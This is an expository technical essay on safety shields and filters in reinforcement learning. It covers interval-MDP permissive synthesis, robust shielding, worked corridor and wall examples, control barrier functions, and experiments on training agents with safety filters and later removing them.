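A strategy can exceed its risk limit if the probabilities used to compute it are wrong. An interval MDP gives a range for each probability, and a strategy must meet the limit for every combination of values in those ranges. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, compute the multi-strategy that allows the most actions under this condition.

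In their example, a robot must reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.65. It can play a fast action, which succeeds with an estimated probability of 0.78, or a safer medium action, which it has to play twice. If the estimates may be off by 0.05, the multi-strategy can allow both actions. If they may be off by 0.1, it can allow only the fast one, but lowering the required probability to 0.6 lets it allow both again.

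The medium action suffers more because it takes two steps and the error applies to each. Suppose each medium step has an estimated success probability of 0.9, a value that fits these results. Two steps then succeed with probability 0.81, which is better than the fast action. With an error of 0.1, the worst case is 0.8² = 0.64 for the medium action and 0.68 for the fast one, so the designer has to forbid the medium action despite its better estimate.

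Huynh and colleagues adapt the integer program of Dräger and colleagues. Their direct method uses one constraint for each extreme combination of probabilities, so the number of constraints can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states. In their second method, it grows only linearly. In the largest of three aircraft collision-avoidance models, the second method reduced the number of constraints from 2.8 million to about 60,000 and the running time from 145 seconds to 4. When actions had few possible outcomes, the direct method was usually faster.

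Across four kinds of models, the multi-strategies allowed between 67% and almost 100% of the actions in states where the agent had a choice. A single robust strategy allows only 24% to 50%, since it permits one action per state. This comparison shows the benefit of permissiveness, but not how many actions robustness rules out. To find that number, one would have to solve the same models with exact probabilities and count how many more actions the multi-strategy could allow.

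Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields for an MDP whose probabilities the designer can only estimate from samples. They compute a confidence interval for each probability and guard against the worst values in the intervals. The shield keeps a risk budget y, which starts at the permitted total. On each turn, the agent proposes an action and a budget v(t) for every possible next state t. For a single action, the shield accepts the proposal if

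max Σ μ(t) · v(t) ≤ y

The maximum is over all probability distributions μ that fit the intervals. Each v(t) must be at least as large as the risk the agent cannot avoid from t, so v(t) is 1 if t is unsafe. The budget for the state that occurs becomes the new y.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every strategy that follows these rules is safe. They also prove that, under mild conditions, every safe strategy has a counterpart that follows the rules and earns practically the same reward. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the shield here receives more information. In the two-room example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and can assign 1 to room A and 0 to room B, or the reverse. Its proposal thus commits it to a plan for the room it will not enter, which the history does not contain. However, the agent has to choose budgets as well as actions, so the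 shield cannot be added to a finished controller that only outputs actions.

In the corridor, uncertainty about the probability of a push can reduce the number of risky actions the designer can allow. If the designer knows that the probability is 0.01, a budget of 0.03 covers three risky actions. If the designer has only counted ten pushes in 1,000 turns, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.018, and the budget covers only one. With 100 pushes in 10,000 turns, the interval extends to about 0.012, and the budget covers two. Allowing the third would require several million observations, because three risks of 0.01 use up almost the whole budget.

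Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured how much reward robust shields lose, instead of how many actions they forbid. They trained agents in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the robust shields led to lower rewards, and in one Pacman version the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit. With more samples, rewards came close to those under a shield that used the exact probabilities. Agents whose shield treated the estimates as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

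The robust shields met the limit in the tests, but each safety figure comes from 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. The main evidence that these shields are safe is therefore the proof, which holds with the confidence level of the intervals.

The proof also requires the model to include every possible outcome, but a two-step push may be possible even if it never occurs in 10,000 turns. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer knows which outcomes are possible or that each possible outcome has a minimum probability. In the corridor, if that minimum is 0.005, 10,000 turns with 100 ordinary pushes and no two-step pushes are enough to rule out a two-step push with high confidence. If a two-step push could be much rarer than that, the shield offers no guarantee against it,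 and the agent's only protection is its distance from the pit.

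## Margin, interventions and freedom compared

A shield can keep the agent away from the pit through the action it substitutes for a forbidden one, or by forbidding more actions. Forbidding more actions always reduces the agent's freedom, but changing the substitute need not. The corridor is small enough to calculate both effects exactly.

### Three shields in the corridor

Suppose an agent proposes L, S or R at random on every turn, each with probability 1/3, and the environment pushes half the time. Play starts at position 4. At a random moment long after the start, one fault occurs, and L happens instead of the action that the shield passed on. The comparison covers three shields:

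- Shield A allows all nine safe actions and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. At position 2 it turns L into S, and at position 1 it turns both L and S into R.
- Shield B allows the same nine actions but always substitutes R, as the distance criterion would.
- Shield C allows only the six actions that preserve fault tolerance, and substitutes R.

Under each shield, the agent's position is a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next position depend only on the current one. Let p₁ to p₄ be the long-run shares of turns that start at positions 1 to 4. With shield A, an agent at position 2 plays S two times out of three, and half of those times a push takes it to 1, so it moves from 2 to 1 with probability 1/3. The other probabilities follow in the same way and give

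p₁ = p₁/2 + p₂/3 + p₃/6

p₃ = p₂/6 + p₃/3 + p₄/2

p₄ = p₃/6 + p₄/3

Since the shares add up to 1, the solution is 10/28, 13/28, 4/28 and 1/28. Shield A blocks two of the three proposals at position 1 and one of three at position 2, so it intervenes on 2p₁/3 + p₂/3 of all turns, or 39%. A fault at position 1 is always fatal, and a fault at position 2 is fatal if a push follows. The share of fatal faults is therefore p₁ + p₂/2, or 59%.

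Shield B changes only the replacement for L at position 2, and the shares become 7/30, 13/30, 8/30 and 2/30. Under shield C, the agent never goes below position 3 before the fault and spends half its time at 3 and half at 4. The shield blocks two-thirds of proposals at position 3 and one-third at position 4.

| Shield | Allowed actions, of 12 | Turns spent at position 2 | Interventions | Fatal faults |
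|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 46% | 39% | 59% |
| B | 9 | 43% | 30% | 45% |
| C | 6 | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Shield B beats shield A on interventions and fatal faults and allows exactly the same actions, so a designer can switch from A to B without restricting the agent further. The replacement rule made little difference in the treasure hunt of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, where both rules usually chose the same action. Here the two rules differ at position 2, where the agent spends almost half its time.

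Moving from B to C ensures that no single fault can kill the agent, but the shield then intervenes on half of all turns, and an agent that has to fetch an object from position 2 cannot get there before a fault occurs. After a fault, the agent needs four turns on average to return to position 3 if it lands at position 2, and six if it lands at position 1. A second fault during that time can be fatal.

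The trade-off between B and C depends on the environment. If pushes come on only one turn in ten, B intervenes on 10% of turns and 5% of faults are fatal, while C intervenes on 37% of turns. Choosing C over B then takes more interventions than before to remove a much smaller risk.

### What an intervention count measures

Under A and B, the share of fatal faults is exactly one and a half times the intervention rate, because both depend on how much time the agent spends at positions 1 and 2. Shield C has the most interventions and no fatal faults, so a designer cannot assume that fewer interventions mean a safer agent.

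The intervention count is no better as a measure of freedom. If the designer also forbids L at position 3 in shield B, the shield allows only eight actions but still intervenes on exactly 30% of turns. It corrects the agent more often at position 3, but this is offset by fewer corrections at lower positions, where the agent now spends less time. Fatal faults fall from 45% to 25%, and the share of turns at position 2 falls from 43% to 30%, even though the intervention rate is unchanged.

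The intervention rate also depends heavily on the agent. An agent that always proposes R triggers no interventions under any of these shields. One that always proposes L triggers them on every turn under A and C, and on 75% of turns under B. To find out how much freedom a shield removes, a designer has to hold the agent fixed and look at what that agent can still achieve. The random agent has no task, so interventions can't make it perform worse.

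### Slowing down before the boundary

Engineers who build controllers for cars and robots face the same choice with continuous positions and speeds. They usually call the shield a safety filter. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) compares several filters built from the same value function V, which is positive inside the winning region and zero on its boundary.

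A least restrictive filter lets every action pass while V is positive and takes over only at the boundary. Borquez and colleagues build two versions. The first, like shield B, substitutes the action that steers hardest away from danger. It needs less computation but makes the controls jump between extremes. The second, like shield A, substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one, which is smoother and uses less energy. The corridor doesn't penalize abrupt movement, which is one reason shield B looks like an improvement with no drawbacks there.

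The alternative is a control barrier function, which restricts the system before it reaches the boundary. Let h be a function that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

so h may shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. For a vehicle at distance x from a wall, the designer can take h = x, and the condition then limits the speed towards the wall to αx.

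| Distance from the wall | Limit with α = 0.5 per second | Limit with α = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s |

A vehicle that always drives at the limit gets ever closer to the wall without touching it. Closing the distance from 4 m to 1 m takes 2.8 seconds with α = 0.5 and 0.7 seconds with α = 2.

If the vehicle can brake at 8 m/s², a least restrictive filter allows any speed from which it can still stop before the wall, up to 8 m/s at 4 m and 4 m/s at 1 m. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, a vehicle travelling at 4 m/s when it is 1 m away needs 1.4 m to stop and hits the wall. At 2 m/s, the limit for α = 2, it needs only 0.45 m. But the simple rule works only if the vehicle can slow down as fast as the limit falls. With α = 2, following the limit at 4 m requires braking at 16 m/s², twice what this vehicle can do. The designer has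 to choose a smaller α or add a condition on acceleration.

The corridor also has a barrier condition. In discrete time, h after the next step must be at least ρ times its present value, for some ρ between 0 and 1. A larger α corresponds to a smaller ρ. Let h be the agent's position minus 1, which is zero at the last safe position, and assume a push always follows. The results below use R as the replacement and the same random agent.

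| ρ | Allowed actions | Turns spent at position 2 | Interventions | Fatal faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 43% | 30% | 45% |
| 1/3 | 7 | 25% | 33% | 13% |
| 1/2 | 6 | 17% | 39% | 8% |
| 2/3 | 5 | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The first row is shield B, and the shield in the last row behaves like shield C until the fault. Raising ρ from 0 to 1/3 removes almost three quarters of the fatal faults and adds three interventions per hundred turns, and the agent can still visit position 2. With ρ = 1/2, the shield intervenes about as often as shield A, but only 8% of faults are fatal, compared with 59% for shield A. A designer who considers only B and C would miss these compromises.

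Borquez and colleagues tested the continuous version on a simulated blimp flying at 2 m/s between spherical obstacles. Their parameter γ has the same role as α. With γ = 4, the blimp flew close to the edge of the winning region, and with γ = 0.75 it took a winding, inefficient route. Both least restrictive filters wait until the boundary to intervene, so they have no margin for errors in locating it. They let the blimp slightly penetrate the obstacles because the computer used a finite grid and finite time steps.

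More freedom did not always improve performance either. In a rocket-landing task, where the filter had to ensure that the rocket reached the pad in time, the total cost was lowest at about γ = 1 and slightly higher for larger values. With a larger γ, the filter let the original controller continue until only high-cost corrections could still get the rocket to the pad in time.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) presents barrier-like conditions as a way to relax reachability controllers that never let the safety value fall. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares a family of filters by the states in which each stays inactive. This comparison resembles Cano Córdoba's interference sets and avoids the problems of counting interventions, but it does not account for how often the system visits those states.

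### Learning behind a filter

Unlike a random agent, a learning agent can adapt to its shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce such an agent's long-run performance. Perfect filters correspond to Cano Córdoba's minimal shields, so shields A and B both qualify.

The proof compares the filtered agent with the best strategy that is always safe. The filter never changes a safe strategy, so the agent can still learn the best one. If the agent proposes an unsafe strategy, the filter makes it behave like a safe one, so it cannot achieve a higher reward than the best safe strategy. The filtered agent's maximum reward therefore equals that of the best safe strategy, and any learning algorithm that finds the optimum without a filter also finds it with one.

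The replacement rule therefore does not affect the best reward the agent can eventually earn, although it may affect how fast the agent learns. Forbidding more actions does affect the best reward. For example, if the agent earns a reward for each turn at position 2, it can learn the best safe strategy behind A or B, but behind C it earns nothing until a fault occurs.

The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent will stop proposing forbidden actions. At position 2, shield A plays S whether the agent proposes L or S, so a perfectly trained agent whose best move is to stay there may propose either. The shield's interventions then aren't evidence of lost freedom or poor performance.

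Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a goal between pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They ran each method five times, for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked that the car could still stop afterwards, and it allowed no violations during training. Another used a neural network to estimate safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two unfiltered learning methods. The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. They kept their filters throughout, as the theorem requires, so the experiments did not test what happens when the filters are removed.

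In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents with a limit on risk instead of a ban. In their June 2026 experiment, an agent crosses a grid beside lava, and slippery tiles displace it with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into the lava. They compared training without a shield to training with shields at risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and averaged five runs of each.

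With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training, with few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. The risk threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava. If every slip moves the agent one tile closer and it cannot recover in between, a risk of 0.01 corresponds to two slips in a row and a risk of 0.001 to three. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.001 is then much like requiring the agent to tolerate one more fault.

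In a second task, the agent had to avoid an adversary that patrolled the grid on a fixed route, and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture reliably. Forbidding actions therefore improved the agent's performance in this task.

These were pre-shields, so the agent could not propose a forbidden action and there were no interventions to count. The agent also never learned the consequences of those actions. Pranger and Könighofer compare shielded with unshielded training but do not test how an agent trained with a shield behaves after the shield is removed.

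### When the shield is learning too

Both of those shields start from a known model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Its program, published in August 2026, estimates the probabilities while the agent learns and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield allows actions after which the agent can stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and those nearly as safe.

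The experiments covered 21 configurations in five environments, and each run was repeated 100 times. In the "gravity" environment, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The table gives the final policy's average reward and its probability of crashing in an episode.

| Shield in the gravity environment | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
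| Exact probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned, looks 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Learned, looks 50 steps ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Learned, looks 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Learned, looks 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Comparison with the shield that uses exact probabilities separates two losses that an intervention count would combine. The fall from 30.35 to 19.86 is roughly the loss due to avoiding crashes. The further fall to 8.27, at about the same level of safety, comes from having to learn the model. A shield built from wide estimates blocks some actions because they are dangerous and others because the agent has rarely tried them, and more data can remove only the second kind of restriction.

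The agent ignores the shield on 5% of its steps and tries an action at random. When Brorholt and colleagues limited these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the environments it missed better ones. The designer has to accept some danger during training to make the shield less restrictive later.

In three environments, the agent's reward dropped after an update to the shield and then recovered. The agent had learned which proposals worked well with the old shield, and the new shield changed their effects. In the "antlion" environment, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 lowered the final reward from 6.06 to −10.74 and raised the rate of unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 9.7%. Frequent updates did better elsewhere. The program returns both the policy and the final shield, and the results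 do not show that the policy would be safe without the shield.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a shield after training can also make an agent act suboptimally, because the shield changes the agent's environment. It proposes that the agent simulate its interaction with the shield and adjust its choices before acting.

### Taking the filter away

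A designer may still want to remove the filter after training, because it needs too much computation or information that a robot's sensors cannot supply. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) test whether the agent stays safe without it. They trained agents to cross a two-dimensional area with obstacles and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. Some agents trained with a barrier filter, some with an extra penalty for proposing actions that violated the barrier condition or differed from the filter's correction, and some with both.

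| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The first agent looks almost as good as the second while its filter is on, but does worse than an agent that never had a filter once it is removed. Its success during training came largely from the filter, which could not be seen from the success rate alone. Counting interventions would have helped here, because when an agent gains nothing from its unsafe proposals, repeated corrections are a sign that it has not learned to avoid them.

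The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is smaller than the sampling error of 1,000 trials. The filter prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. It also seems to have helped when Yang and colleagues disturbed the agent's movements. Under those disturbances and without a filter, the agent trained with both methods succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with the penalty alone. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both methods. Without a filter, the real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 0.3 m high, which a robot trained without the barrier terms could not do.

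The corridor shows why a filter can leave an agent unprepared. At position 1, shield B plays R whatever the agent proposes, so all three proposals have the same consequences and the agent has no reason to prefer R. If the designer removes the shield and the agent still picks at random at position 1, it falls on half of its turns there. Shield C, which has the greatest margin, leaves the agent even less prepared and can make it the most dependent on its shield, because during training the agent visits positions 1 and 2 only if a fault takes it there.

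*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) addresses both problems. Its agents are discs that have to cross a 10 × 10 m arena without hitting obstacles or each other, and a central barrier filter corrects their actions during training. The agents learn only from the actions that the filter executed, so that they don't overrate unsafe proposals. To fill in the missing states, the researchers generate artificial near-collisions, compute the filter's action in each one and train the agents to imitate it. The table gives results without the filter for agents that trained in a team of three with four obstacles, over 300 episodes per entry. The last column gives results for the same agents in a team of 16 with two obstacles.

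| Training | Episodes with a collision, 3 agents | Agents reaching their goal, 3 agents | Episodes with a collision, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning behind the filter | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Imitation near collisions only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| Executed actions and imitation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |

Imitation makes these agents safe in unfamiliar situations, but it also keeps some of them from reaching their goals. Some of these failures come from unavoidable caution in a crowded space, since even under the filter itself only 95% of agents reach their goals.

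Gadipudi and colleagues also retested the penalty method of Yang and colleagues. It worked well with one agent, but with three agents, four obstacles and the same limited sensing, 44% of episodes had a collision and only 11% of agents reached their goals. The penalty discourages an agent from approaching any obstacle, but every route through a crowded crossing passes near one, so an agent can reduce its interventions by giving up its task. The retest used a different learning algorithm from the original, so the results may understate how well the method can work.

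For agents that control their speed directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on how far imperfect imitation can take them past the safe boundary. If an agent never exceeds the barrier's speed limit by more than ν, h never falls below −ν/α. In the wall example with α = 2, a vehicle that is always 0.1 m/s too fast can overshoot the boundary by at most 5 cm, so placing the boundary 5 cm in front of the wall prevents a collision. The overshoot does not keep growing over time because the speed limit tightens as the vehicle gets closer to the wall.

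A trained network is not guaranteed to satisfy such a bound in every state, so the evidence that it does is statistical. The agents with limited sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings, but 300 collision-free episodes in one setting are still compatible with a collision rate of about 1%. The advantage is that each agent chooses an action in 0.6 milliseconds, whatever the size of the team, while the central filter takes 16.9 milliseconds for 20 agents and requires all their positions and proposed actions.

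*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), by contrast, keeps the same filter in training and deployment. The agent learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections, and its dependence on the filter does no harm as long as the filter remains in place and working.
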